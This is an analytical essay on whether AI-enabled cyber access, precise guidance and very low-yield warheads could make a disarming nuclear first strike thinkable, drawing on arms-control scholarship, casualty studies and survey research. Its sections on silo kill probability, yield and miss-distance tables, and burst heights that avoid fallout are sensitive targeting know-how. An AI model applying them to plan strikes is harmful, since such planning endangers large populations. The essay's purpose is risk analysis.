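A disarming strike needs cyber access that works at a particular minute, perhaps years after the attacker obtained it. If the defender has a 2 percent chance each month of discovering any one intrusion, a single intrusion has about a 48 percent chance of lasting three years, but five independent ones have less than a 3 percent chance of all lasting that long. The attacker might not learn which intrusions it had lost, because a program hidden in an isolated network can seldom send data out without being detected.

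The defender can also remove an attacker's access by accident. A routine update may repair the flaw, or a technician may replace the computer, without anyone having noticed the intruder. However, the United States has to certify rigorously that its main warning and communication satellites will work as intended, and similar checks on other systems can make engineers slow to change them. A known flaw could therefore stay open longer in a nuclear system than in a web browser.

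Testing may be the attacker's biggest problem. Fetter and Sankaran argue that a state could hardly test a cyber weapon reliably against a rival's real systems in peacetime. A full trial would reveal the weapon and give the rival a chance to fix the flaw it exploits. The defender can test its own command system as often as it likes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a declassified instruction from US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. The instruction treats the command system as something to test and assigns numbers to its reliability. An attacker could practise on a replica, and AI could help build a good one from stolen documents. But the replica would include only what the attacker knew about, so it could omit an important backup, such as a radio that had not been used for years.

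A cyber attack can disable equipment without achieving its military purpose. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia hacked the satellite company Viasat and made its modems unusable to try to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting effectively. There have been more than 100 cyber attacks on satellite systems during the war, but none of the others was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran infer that such attacks may work only once, when the victim does not expect them.

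They conclude that cyber weapons are unlikely to add much to the temptation to start a nuclear war, but that a state that had already decided to attack might use unproven ones to improve its odds. A cautious planner would then not rely on hacking and would treat any launch orders it blocked as a bonus. If 30 weapons survived the strike and half their crews never received a launch order, only 15 would be launched, but the planner would have had to accept the risk that all 30 would be.

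Defenders can use AI as well, and they have the advantage of owning the software, so they can search all of it and repair the flaws they find. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which protects American military networks as well as spying on foreign ones, has access to Mythos Preview. A hacker needs only one flaw to steal secrets, so a defender protecting them must fix every flaw. But to silence a nuclear force, a hacker has to close every communication route, because orders can still get through if one stays open.

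AI hacking tools are also spreading. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June 2026 warning from the cyber agencies of five English-speaking allies as an admission that nobody can confine these tools to well-meaning users. A nuclear power would be in most danger if a rival's private models were much better than its own, because it might be unable to find the flaws the rival was using.

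### Spying that looks like preparation

Nuclear powers want to know how their rivals' command systems work, even if they never intend to attack those systems. A program planted to gather that information may give its owner much of the access needed for sabotage, so a state that finds one cannot be sure whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. Fetter and Sankaran, drawing on Stanford researcher Herbert Lin's 2021 book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, warn that leaders in a crisis might mistake harmless spying for the start of a first strike.

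Finding an intruder in their command network would alarm leaders much more in a crisis than in calm times. Suppose they think a rival preparing to attack is three times as likely to have broken in as one that is not. If they had put the chance of an attack at 5 percent, finding an intruder should raise their estimate to about 14 percent. If a crisis had already raised it to 30 percent, it should rise to about 56 percent. AI that is better at detecting intruders could therefore cause more of these scares, although it would also remove some real threats.

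Many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which makes attacks on them easier to misread. Hays notes that the main American satellites for nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic. An enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to attack them, even without meaning to weaken America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Lin's book also discusses this danger, and Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a Chinese attack on American warning satellites. China might want only to weaken missile defences around Taiwan, but American leaders could think it was blinding them before a nuclear strike. Acton (2018) points out in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that the first Trump administration threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked American command systems. Cortino and Murphy add that a third party could stage an attack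 and make another state appear responsible.

A rival might even reveal its access on purpose. Lin describes a state disabling one important system in a crisis and threatening to disable others unless it gets its way. The threat could be a bluff, and the demonstration would show the victim what to repair, but the victim could not quickly confirm that its other systems were safe. Leaders who believe they may soon lose control of their weapons have a reason to use them early or loosen the rules for launching them, even if they are wrong.

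### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimize the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. In a law for the 2022 fiscal year, the US Congress ordered a review whose subjects include cyber threats. Other US laws require a yearly assessment of whether the command system could work under cyber attack.

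The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that account for AI. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organization, argues that earlier reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations outside the launch chain. A president with full authority over the order to fire could still base the decision on a faulty assessment from a model that neither the president nor any adviser present understood.

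A state can carry out such a review alone, without a treaty or revealing anything to its rivals. It could also use the review to protect its ability to retaliate, by having a team with the best available models try to break every link and checking whether one route always survives. The stated purpose of fail-safe reviews is narrower, mainly to prevent unauthorized launches. Adding more locks without testing whether a genuine order could still get through might reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk that such an order is blocked.

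## Whether a strike with few casualties would be easier to order

An attacker that could find a rival's weapons, destroy them and silence their crews would still need a leader willing to start a nuclear war. Pimpale thinks better missile guidance could make leaders more willing. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead, which can burst in the air and leave little fallout. Fewer people would die, so leaders and voters would have less reason to object. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a toll "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start".

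### Accuracy and the size of the warhead

The chance that a warhead destroys a silo depends on the ratio of its lethal radius (*LR*) to its median miss distance (*CEP*):

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*LR*/*CEP*)²).

The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so a designer who halves the miss distance can cut the yield to one-eighth without lowering *P*.

The table applies the formula to a silo like the American ones of the early 1980s, which a half-megaton warhead would destroy from 300 metres away. It doesn't account for warheads that fail to arrive or explode.

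| Yield | Lethal radius | Chance with a 100 m median miss | With 50 m | With 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kilotons | 300 m | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 kilotons | 175 m | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 kilotons | 65 m | 25% | 69% | over 99% |
| 0.3 kilotons | 25 m | 4% | 16% | 86% |

These results roughly match Pimpale's figures of 5 kilotons for a median miss of 50 metres and 0.3 kilotons for a median miss of 10 to 15 metres. Several countries have shorter-range missiles that can land within 50 metres, but no intercontinental missile is that accurate. Pimpale expects AI to close the gap because much of the work is in signal processing and warhead software. But software alone may not be enough, because wind and uneven wear on the heat shield push a falling warhead off course. Landing within 15 metres would probably require a warhead that can steer until the last seconds.

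So far, the United States has mostly used better accuracy to make its warheads more likely to destroy their targets. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), calculate that the best American land-based warhead had a 54 percent chance of destroying a Soviet silo in 1985 and that its successor has about a 75 percent chance. The chance for submarine warheads rose from under 10 percent to about 80, or to 90 in the Belfer Center summary of their work. In their model, an attack on 200 silos with two warheads each would have left 42 intact in 1985 and could leave none today. At 80 percent per warhead, such an attack would still leave about eight silos intact, so destroying all of them must depend on other improvements, such as quickly reassigning the targets of missiles that fail.

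Yields have fallen much less. More than 98 percent of the warheads on American long-range missiles have fixed yields of 90 to 455 kilotons, according to the Princeton physicist von Hippel (2023) in *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* He quotes the weapons designer Steven Younger, who wrote in 2009 that there had been no political support for reducing yields as accuracy improved. Younger thought that warheads of about 10 kilotons could destroy 90 percent of the targets that still needed a nuclear weapon. The United States has about 1,000 bombs and cruise missiles with low-yield settings, some as low as 0.3 kilotons, but aircraft would take hours to deliver them, and a rival that detected the aircraft could fire its silo-based missiles first. A fast strike with low-yield warheads would therefore require a new arsenal as well as better guidance.

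### Burst height and fallout

Most of the radioactivity in fallout comes from the fragments of split uranium and plutonium atoms. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil and debris, and the fragments stick to this material. The heavier grains land within hours, while they are still dangerously radioactive. If the fireball stays clear of the ground, the fragments condense into particles so fine that they drift for weeks and lose most of their radioactivity before they come down.

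*The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1977 US government handbook, gives the minimum burst height for avoiding significant local fallout as about 55 × *W*^0.4 metres, where *W* is the yield in kilotons. A 500-kiloton warhead would have to burst about 660 metres up, more than twice its lethal radius against the silo in the table. A 0.3-kiloton warhead would have to burst only about 34 metres up, not much more than its lethal radius of 25 metres. The ground reflects and strengthens the blast directly beneath an explosion, so the small warhead might still destroy the silo from that height.

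Low yield makes it possible to attack a hard target with an airburst, but it leaves little margin for error. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, say that accurate nuclear weapons could destroy hard targets with virtually no fallout. Two years later they wrote that destroying such targets typically takes a burst close to the ground. The statements are compatible only if the weapons are very small and very accurate. An attacker that wanted to be sure of destroying a silo would be tempted to detonate the weapon closer to the ground.

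Even a ground burst would produce far less fallout if the weapon were tiny. A 0.3-kiloton explosion makes about a thousandth as many radioactive fragments as one of 475 kilotons, the yield of the largest American submarine warhead. Deaths from fallout therefore depend even more on yield than on burst height.

### Estimates of deaths

In their 2017 article, "The New Era of Counterforce", Lieber and Press used US Defense Department fallout software to compare the deaths from two possible attacks on five hardened nuclear sites in North Korea. The software predicted 2 to 3 million deaths if 475-kiloton warheads burst at ground level, and fewer than 100 if 0.3-kiloton bombs burst in the air. Both attacks had a high chance of destroying the sites.

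Older studies of attacks on the superpowers estimated many more casualties, partly because they included many more targets. In *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel described the first tools outside government for calculating deaths from such attacks. Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* (1988) covered attacks on 1,215 American and 1,740 Soviet military sites, most of them missile silos or launch centres.

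| Attack | Weapons | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet attack on American nuclear forces, 1988 estimate | About 3,000 warheads, 1,300 megatons in all | 12–27 million |
| American attack on Soviet nuclear forces, 1988 estimate | Just over 4,000 warheads, 800 megatons in all | 15–32 million |
| Soviet attack on American silos only, 1986 estimate cited by Pimpale | Half-megaton ground bursts | 2.3–15.1 million |
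| Five North Korean sites, Lieber and Press | 475-kiloton ground bursts | 2–3 million |
| Five North Korean sites, Lieber and Press | 0.3-kiloton air bursts | Under 100 |
| Disarming strike on a major power, Pimpale | Mostly 0.3-kiloton warheads | Tens of thousands |

The ranges for the superpowers are wide because nobody knows how large the fires would be or how much radiation people in wartime could survive. The low estimates use the blast damage at Hiroshima and assume that a dose of 4.5 grays, the standard unit of absorbed radiation, kills half of those exposed. The high estimates add firestorms and lower that dose to 2.5 grays. The death toll also depends on shelter and wind, and February winds were the deadliest in both countries. *The Effects of Nuclear War* says that official American studies understated what an American first strike would do, because nearly all of them assumed that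 the Soviet Union had struck first and had taken precautions to protect its people.

Pimpale's figure is much less solid than the others. It is based on the expectation that 0.3-kiloton warheads would do almost no damage beyond the silos, and Pimpale does not model the attack. If there were 2,000 targets, a toll of 10,000 to 100,000 would average only 5 to 50 deaths per target. That is believable for a silo in the desert but not for a large naval base.

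### From a few remote sites to a whole arsenal

Small warheads would help most against China's new silos, in three fields near Yumen, Hami and Ordos in the north and north-west. Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks on China's New Missile Silo Fields*, warn that an attack under present American plans, with one or two warheads per silo, could spread lethal doses of radiation hundreds of kilometres downwind. Very low-yield warheads would remove most of that danger. But aiming four at each of the roughly 320 silos would take about 1,280 warheads, and the United States has only about 25 reduced-yield missile warheads, each with a reported yield of about 10 kilotons.

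Greater precision reduces casualties less when the target covers an area. The 1988 study assigned each airbase one ground burst and about 15 air bursts to destroy bombers that were already taking off. Better aim would not shrink the area those bursts had to cover. A 0.3-kiloton weapon covers about a fiftieth of the area that a 100-kiloton weapon does, so an attacker would need about fifty times as many weapons and would still destroy the same area. The 1986 study estimated that blast would kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people around American bomber bases and 100,000 to 200,000 around the silos.

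Mobile launchers that had left their garrisons would also increase casualties. Lieber and Press note that low-yield air bursts can destroy them without fallout, which is true if the attacker knows almost exactly where they are. If China's launchers were on the move, destroying them might take 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons, even if the attacker fired as soon as it located them. Each warhead would destroy launchers over about 26 square kilometres. At China's average population density, roughly 4 million people would live in the area the blasts covered, and many would die even without fallout. A low-casualty strike on China would therefore have to hit the launchers while they were still in their garrisons.

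Command centres are the hardest targets to attack without killing civilians, because many are in cities. Von Hippel estimates that a single 200-kiloton air burst over the headquarters of the Russian General Staff, near the Kremlin, would kill more than 250,000 civilians. If deaths fell in proportion to the area destroyed, a 10-kiloton weapon would kill about 34,000 and a 0.3-kiloton one about 3,000. An unofficial reconstruction of the American war plan in 2001 counted 87 command and communications targets in Moscow alone. Hitting all of them with the smallest weapons could cause more deaths than Pimpale's entire estimate, and those weapons might not reach the bunkers underneath. Younger reserved 500-kiloton earth-penetrating warheads for most of the targets that a 10-kiloton weapon could not destroy.

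An attacker could spare cities and rely on hackers to cut communications. The 1988 study found that an attack on only one class of target, such as silos or bomber bases, would still kill at least a million people in every case but one, though it assumed Cold War yields. With small warheads, a surprise attack on silos and remote garrisons might kill tens of thousands. A strike that also hit alert bombers, dispersed launchers and command centres would probably kill hundreds of thousands or millions.

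### Public support for nuclear use

Survey experiments can partly show whether a lower death toll would reduce public opposition to a strike. Researchers describe a crisis to people and vary one detail, such as the number of deaths, between randomly chosen groups.

In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which a national sample of Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria, and that either a nuclear or a conventional strike on it would kill about 1,000 civilians. Fewer than one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 percent chance of success, but about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent. Many who opposed nuclear use worried about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

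In Sagan and Valentino's 2017 experiment, Americans considered a hypothetical war with Iran, which had attacked an American aircraft carrier. The president could either continue a ground invasion in which 20,000 Americans would die or drop a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 percent if it would kill 2 million. With either death toll, nearly 60 percent said they would approve of the bombing once the president had ordered it.

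In 2019, Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino surveyed 3,000 Americans about a scenario closer to a disarming strike, an American attack on North Korea to destroy its nuclear weapons. About a third preferred to attack, and that share did not change significantly when the expected number of North Korean deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million.

If these answers are a good guide, reducing the death toll would not gain an attacker much public support at home, because many Americans would accept far more foreign deaths than Pimpale's strike would cause. Most respondents did not want to attack North Korea even at the lower toll, so something other than the number of enemy dead decided their answer.

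Later work suggests that both the country and the wording matter. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found considerable willingness to use nuclear weapons in all four. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated a version of the Iran scenario in which the United States would destroy the city with conventional bombs. They found that Americans strongly believed it was wrong to target civilians, and that support depended on whether the questions prompted people to consider law and ethics. A public debate would raise those issues, but there would be no time for one before a surprise attack.

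None of these experiments asked about a surprise attack on a country that could destroy dozens of American cities if the attack went wrong. Respondents also received odds of success that no intelligence agency could honestly offer.

### The nuclear taboo and the views of leaders

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States did not use them in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although none of its battlefield opponents could have answered with a large nuclear attack on America. Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong even if it would be advantageous. The taboo grew from public revulsion and diplomacy, and leaders eventually took it for granted.

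On this account, using even a small nuclear weapon breaks the taboo, which applies to the kind of weapon and draws much of its strength from having no exceptions for low yields or remote targets. Von Hippel similarly thinks that all nuclear-armed states see a clear line between conventional and nuclear war, and no clear line beyond it. If they are right, Pimpale's strike would face nearly the same moral barrier as one that killed many more people. The American public seems to hold the taboo less firmly, since support for nuclear use in the surveys rose sharply when it offered a military advantage.

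But Tannenwald's account is mainly about leaders, and surveys of the public cannot refute it. A respondent answers in a few minutes and bears no responsibility for the consequences, whereas a president would hear from military officers, lawyers and allies, and would know that an error could kill millions of Americans. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. War games are closer to the real decision than surveys, but no lives depended on them, and these players did not have very small, accurate weapons to choose from.

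Leaders have also rejected nuclear options for practical reasons. During the 1991 war with Iraq, the American defence secretary asked for a study of using small nuclear weapons against Iraqi troops. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that damaging a single dispersed division would have taken a considerable number. If that was the deciding reason, more effective weapons might have changed the decision. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an official who calls a nuclear weapon impractical is expressing a moral objection, a military judgement or both.

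Law may push leaders towards smaller weapons. Since 2013 the American government has accepted that its nuclear plans must follow the law of armed conflict, and military lawyers now review them. Sagan and Weiner (2021) argue that the law requires the United States to use conventional weapons or the lowest nuclear yield that will achieve the military objective. The law also requires expected civilian harm to be proportionate to the military advantage, which includes lives saved by preventing further attacks.

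Sagan and Weiner apply this to two imagined cases of retaliation. They judge that if North Korea had destroyed San Francisco, an American nuclear strike on its remaining weapons might be lawful because it could prevent more such attacks. After a limited Russian nuclear attack in Europe, however, a large strike on Russia's arsenal would be disproportionate, because too many Russian weapons would survive for the strike to justify the deaths it caused. If AI made it likely that such a strike could disarm Russia and kill few civilians, an American lawyer would have a weaker case against it. Sagan and Weiner do not consider whether starting such a war would be legal. An unprovoked surprise attack would violate the United Nations Charter however few people it killed.

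### Disarming a rival without nuclear weapons

Conventional weapons would avoid the nuclear taboo and kill the fewest people. States have already used them against nuclear forces: Ukraine damaged Russian bombers with drones in 2025, and India struck Pakistani bases thought to have nuclear missions. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. Both attacks were far too small to disarm either country, but they show that leaders will order a conventional strike on nuclear forces when they expect few deaths.

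Destroying a whole arsenal this way would be much harder. Lieber and Press estimate that the most powerful American conventional bomb has a yield equal to 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with 300 tons for the weakest nuclear setting. By the cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon's lethal radius is about 4.5 times as large, so against the silo in the table, the conventional bomb's would be between 5 and 6 metres instead of 25. A bomb with a median miss of 5 metres would have about a 58 percent chance of success, and one with a median miss of 3 metres about 91 percent. Jamming or bad weather could easily make bombs miss by a few more metres.

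Lieber and Press still think conventional weapons can destroy most kinds of nuclear targets, such as parked aircraft and exposed launchers. In letters published by the American Physical Society (2018), Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald reply that this claim is too broad and lacks evidence. South Korea has tried to build a conventional force that could threaten North Korea's nuclear weapons, and North Korea is already designing its arsenal to survive such an attack.

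A conventional strike can also look nuclear until it lands. If hundreds of missiles flew towards Russian silos, Russian leaders could not tell from radar what the warheads contained, and they might fire before finding out. Stealthy drones smuggled close to their targets would avoid this problem, but the attacker would have to place them near hundreds of guarded sites without anyone noticing.

A cyber attack that blocked every launch order might kill nobody, so leaders might see it as a reversible step short of war and find it easy to order. But it could still lead to nuclear war. The victim would still have its weapons when it restored its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy them during the blackout or persuade the victim to surrender them. Miskelley warns in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* that leaders who doubt their command systems might lash out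 instead of acting deliberately.

### Retaliation and the victim's view

Leaders may hold back from a strike because they fear retaliation, rather than because of how many enemies it would kill. American Affairs estimates that 40 Chinese warheads of 300 kilotons each, aimed at large American cities, would kill about 8 million people immediately and seriously injure 16 million. An American president who could use smaller warheads to reduce Chinese deaths from several million to 20,000 would still face that risk if enough Chinese missiles survived.

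They may even increase it. Suppose an attacker aims four 0.3-kiloton warheads at each of 320 silos, and all of them arrive. With a median miss of 15 metres, they would very probably destroy every silo. If jamming widened the miss to 25 metres, about 19 silos would survive on average. The same error would barely affect 100-kiloton warheads. Sagan and Weiner describe how planners must weigh confidence in destroying a target against harm to civilians. A leader who feared retaliation above all would have good reason to choose the larger warheads, even with a low-casualty option available.

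The nearest historical case is Kaysen's plan for a limited first strike during the Berlin crisis, which might have killed about half a million people. Kennedy asked the military whether such a strike was feasible, but the next war plan did not include the option, and nobody knows whether he would have ordered it. Kaysen warned that the strike could miss some weapons and that the Soviets could retaliate against American cities. A lower Soviet death toll would not have removed those risks.

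The victim might not recognize the attacker's restraint. Warning sensors can count missiles and estimate where they will land, but they cannot measure the yield of a warhead that has not exploded. When General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Kennedy on the war plan, he doubted that the Soviet Union could tell an attack on military targets from a total attack. Scientific American quotes him as saying that limiting the attack had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure". Very small warheads would weaken his point about casualties, but Russian leaders would still have to decide how to respond before they knew how many people had died. They might also care more about losing most of their deterrent than about how few civilians the attack had killed.

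Belief in a clean strike could be dangerous even if nobody ordered one. In a 2018 reply to Lieber and Press, von Hippel said that publicizing the vulnerability of Russian and Chinese forces encourages worst-case thinking in both countries and makes a false alarm more believable. The effect may be strongest in smaller nuclear powers. Defense Priorities, citing the political scientist Vipin Narang, says they have an incentive to "go early and go massively" before an enemy can disarm them.

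### Low casualties as an aid to deterrence

Lieber and Press argue that such weapons could also prevent nuclear war. They worry less about a surprise attack than about a weaker state, such as North Korea, that is losing a conventional war to the United States. Its leaders might expect prison or death if they lost, so they could use a nuclear weapon to force the United States to stop fighting. An American threat to kill millions of civilians in response might not be believable, especially if fallout would drift over allies such as South Korea and Japan. A threat to destroy the state's remaining nuclear weapons with few deaths would be easier to believe. Lieber and Press hope it would persuade the losing leaders to accept a safe way out instead.

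The first Trump administration used related reasoning when it reduced the yield of roughly 25 submarine warheads to about 10 kilotons. It wanted Russia to believe that the United States would respond to a small nuclear attack. Critics feared that smaller weapons would make it easier to cross from conventional to nuclear war. Von Hippel doubts this, and wants low-yield settings on all American missile warheads to spare civilians if deterrence fails. He would make the lowest yield the default, so that a president would have to choose a larger explosion and the extra deaths it would cause.

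A threat to strike becomes more believable when carrying it out looks less terrible, so weapons that deter a desperate opponent also make a first strike easier to consider. Whether they are worth that danger depends on the rival. Fetter and Glaser (2005), in *Counterforce Revisited*, accept that planning to destroy a rival's small arsenal once a war has begun could be worth the dangers under a narrow set of conditions. They warn the United States against relying on that ability to support a more assertive foreign policy, because doing so would make nuclear war more likely. Russia and China could not assume that an American force built for use against North Korea would never be aimed at them.

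## How certain an attacker would have to be

A leader considering a disarming strike would receive separate estimates of the chance of success against submarines, mobile launchers, silos and the command system, and every part of the plan would have to work in the same hour. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea. If each attack on a submarine has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent. For a 99 percent chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need about 99.9 percent against each.

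The chance of destroying every missile falls quickly as the number of missiles grows. Glaser and Fetter (2016) estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that none of China's roughly 20 silo-based missiles would survive an American first strike. That implies a 97 to 99.7 percent chance of destroying each one. China has since built about 320 more silos. If all of them held missiles and the same rates applied, the chance of destroying every one would be between practically zero and 44 percent, and an average of one to nine missiles would survive.

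These calculations assume that each attack fails independently of the others. But the rival might have a decoy method that the attacker has never detected, which would defeat many attacks at once. The table compares two cases in which an attacker targets ten submarines and each attack has a 5 percent chance of failing.

| Submarines that survive | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if one shared flaw causes them all |
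|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% |
| One | 32% | 0 |
| Two | 7% | 0 |
| Three or more | 1% | 5% (all ten survive) |

The average number of survivors is the same in both columns. The shared flaw makes complete success more likely, but when the strike fails, the whole fleet survives to retaliate.

The attacker would also struggle to account for such a flaw, because its estimate would come from exercises and past tracking. Suppose it had a 99 percent chance of sinking each submarine in normal conditions, and there was a separate 10 percent chance that the rival had an undetected decoy method. The chance of sinking all ten would then be 81 percent instead of 90, and better torpedoes could not raise it above 90.

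### The gain that would justify an attack

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple test for when a first strike would be worth its risks. Let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *V* the gain if it does, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of acting in either case. The strike is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* on average. Tan counts waiting as zero, because a state that waits survives. Attacking is therefore better than waiting only if

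*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

The table sets *I* at 10, in arbitrary units.

| Chance of success | Gain needed if *D* = 1,000 | Gain needed if *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 683 | 6,683 |
| 90% | 122 | 1,122 |
| 99% | 20 | 111 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 20 |

An attacker with a 60 percent chance of success would need a gain worth more than two-thirds as much as the disaster it risks, and hardly any peacetime aim is worth that much. Raising the chance from 90 to 99 percent divides the required gain by 11.

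A leader would have to allow for error in the estimate of *p*. Suppose the leader is 90 percent sure that advisers are right to put the chance of success at 99 percent, but thinks the true figure might otherwise be 50 percent. The overall chance of success is then about 94 percent, and with *D* at 1,000 the required gain rises from 20 to 73. Most of the risk of failure comes from the 10 percent chance that the advisers are wrong.

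The model also treats failure as a single outcome, although one surviving warhead would do far less damage than a hundred. It leaves out any aversion to risking a country's existence. Even a perfect strike might lead to serious harm to the attacker. Other nuclear powers would still be armed, and would have just watched the attacker destroy a rival. Glaser and Fetter cite studies in which crop losses after a regional nuclear war put a billion people at risk of starvation, and a first strike that set cities on fire could have similar effects.

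### Fear of being struck first

The assumption that waiting is safe matters most, and it is least realistic in a crisis. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the rival will strike first and cause the same damage *D*. Waiting then has an expected cost of *qD*, and the required gain falls to

(*I* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*D*) / *p*.

With *p* at 90 percent and *D* at 1,000, the required gain is 122 if the leader sees no danger of being attacked, 67 if the danger is 5 percent, and 11 if it is 10 percent. If the danger is above 11 percent, attacking looks better than waiting even if victory brings no gain.

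The rival can reason in the same way. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, by the economist Schelling (1958), describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might shoot first. Schelling asked whether such fears could reinforce each other when both sides calculated calmly.

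In his simplest model, peace is worth 1 to each state, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each state knows the chance *P* that the other will attack for some irrational reason. Attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h* and waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, so attacking is better when *P* is greater than 1 − *h*. If *P* stays below that limit for both states, their fears do not grow and neither attacks deliberately. If *P* exceeds the limit for either state, both attack.

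The limit is 50 percent when *h* is 0.5 and 10 percent when *h* is 0.9. AI that made disarming strikes more rewarding could therefore push two states towards war even if neither had become more aggressive. Secure retaliation reduces this risk by keeping *h* low, since an attacker gains little from surprise if the victim can still destroy it.

Schelling found that two states' fears compound if they rely on imperfect warning systems. A state that feels more threatened will react to weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has a reason to react to weaker evidence too. Suppose one state's chance of attacking by mistake rises by 1 percentage point. If each state responds to any increase in the other's chance with an increase half as large, the first state's total rise levels off at about 1.3 points. If each responds with an equal increase, the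 danger keeps growing. Schelling concluded that a state might make itself safer by visibly giving up some of its ability to surprise its rival, or even by paying to improve the rival's warning system.

### Whether a few surviving warheads deter as well as many

Supporters of assured destruction and supporters of damage limitation disagree mainly about how much *D* depends on the number of surviving warheads. Robert Jervis, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter hold that a modest number is enough to deter. Glaser and Fetter quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote in 1969 that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". They calculate that 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of the country's output.

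Glaser and Fetter also discuss an official memorandum from the 1960s, according to which the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could reduce American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. They ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million, and it is hard to think of anything.

The historical record gives this view some support. For decades the United States could have destroyed the great majority of China's small long-range force, and it never tried. But it seldom had a strong reason to attack, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books that criticize this school, notes that even their authors accept that major war between nuclear-armed states is unlikely.

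The critics' best evidence is that the superpowers kept building weapons aimed at each other's forces after both could retaliate. They would have had little reason to do so if a few surviving weapons deterred as well as many. The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations and concluded that the superpowers "don't appear to have believed" the theory. The United States has also long resisted acknowledging that it and China are vulnerable to each other, according to Brookings (2019), which adds that a preference for damage limitation does not mean Washington intends to start a nuclear war.

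Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a small arsenal deters in peacetime but becomes a prime target once a war begins. The small Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely but would have greatly increased the damage to the Soviet Union if war had broken out.

In an exchange of letters by Green, Long and colleagues (2017), Matthew Kroenig argued that there is no point at which saving more lives stops mattering, because any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible. Green and Austin Long added that damage limitation can affect a crisis even if it isn't certain to work, as long as the rival believes that a state with some chance of limiting retaliation will take greater risks.

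In a rough calculation, a leader who could win a stake worth 20 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war should accept about a 2 percent risk of war. Halving the loss to 500 raises the acceptable risk to about 4 percent. Glaser and Fetter accept the logic but expect the bargaining advantage to be small while the loss remains enormous. Historical studies disagree. Kroenig says no nuclear-armed state has ever made a military threat to force concessions from one with a superior arsenal. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear superiority helps states deter others but not force concessions from them.

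The two sides disagree much less once they specify whether the leader is choosing in peacetime or in a crisis. In peacetime, the alternative to attacking is peace, and losing ten cities is an unacceptable loss. In a severe crisis, Glaser and Fetter explain, the choice is between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a second strike. Suppose the harm from a rival's full first strike would be 1,000 and the harm from its weakened retaliation would be 300. With *I* at 10, a leader who put the chance of being attacked above 31 percent would do better to strike, despite the certain retaliation. A capability too weak to tempt anyone in peacetime could therefore tempt a frightened leader in a crisis. Spending on counterforce weapons shows that governments wanted this option, but it is poor evidence that they would have used it.

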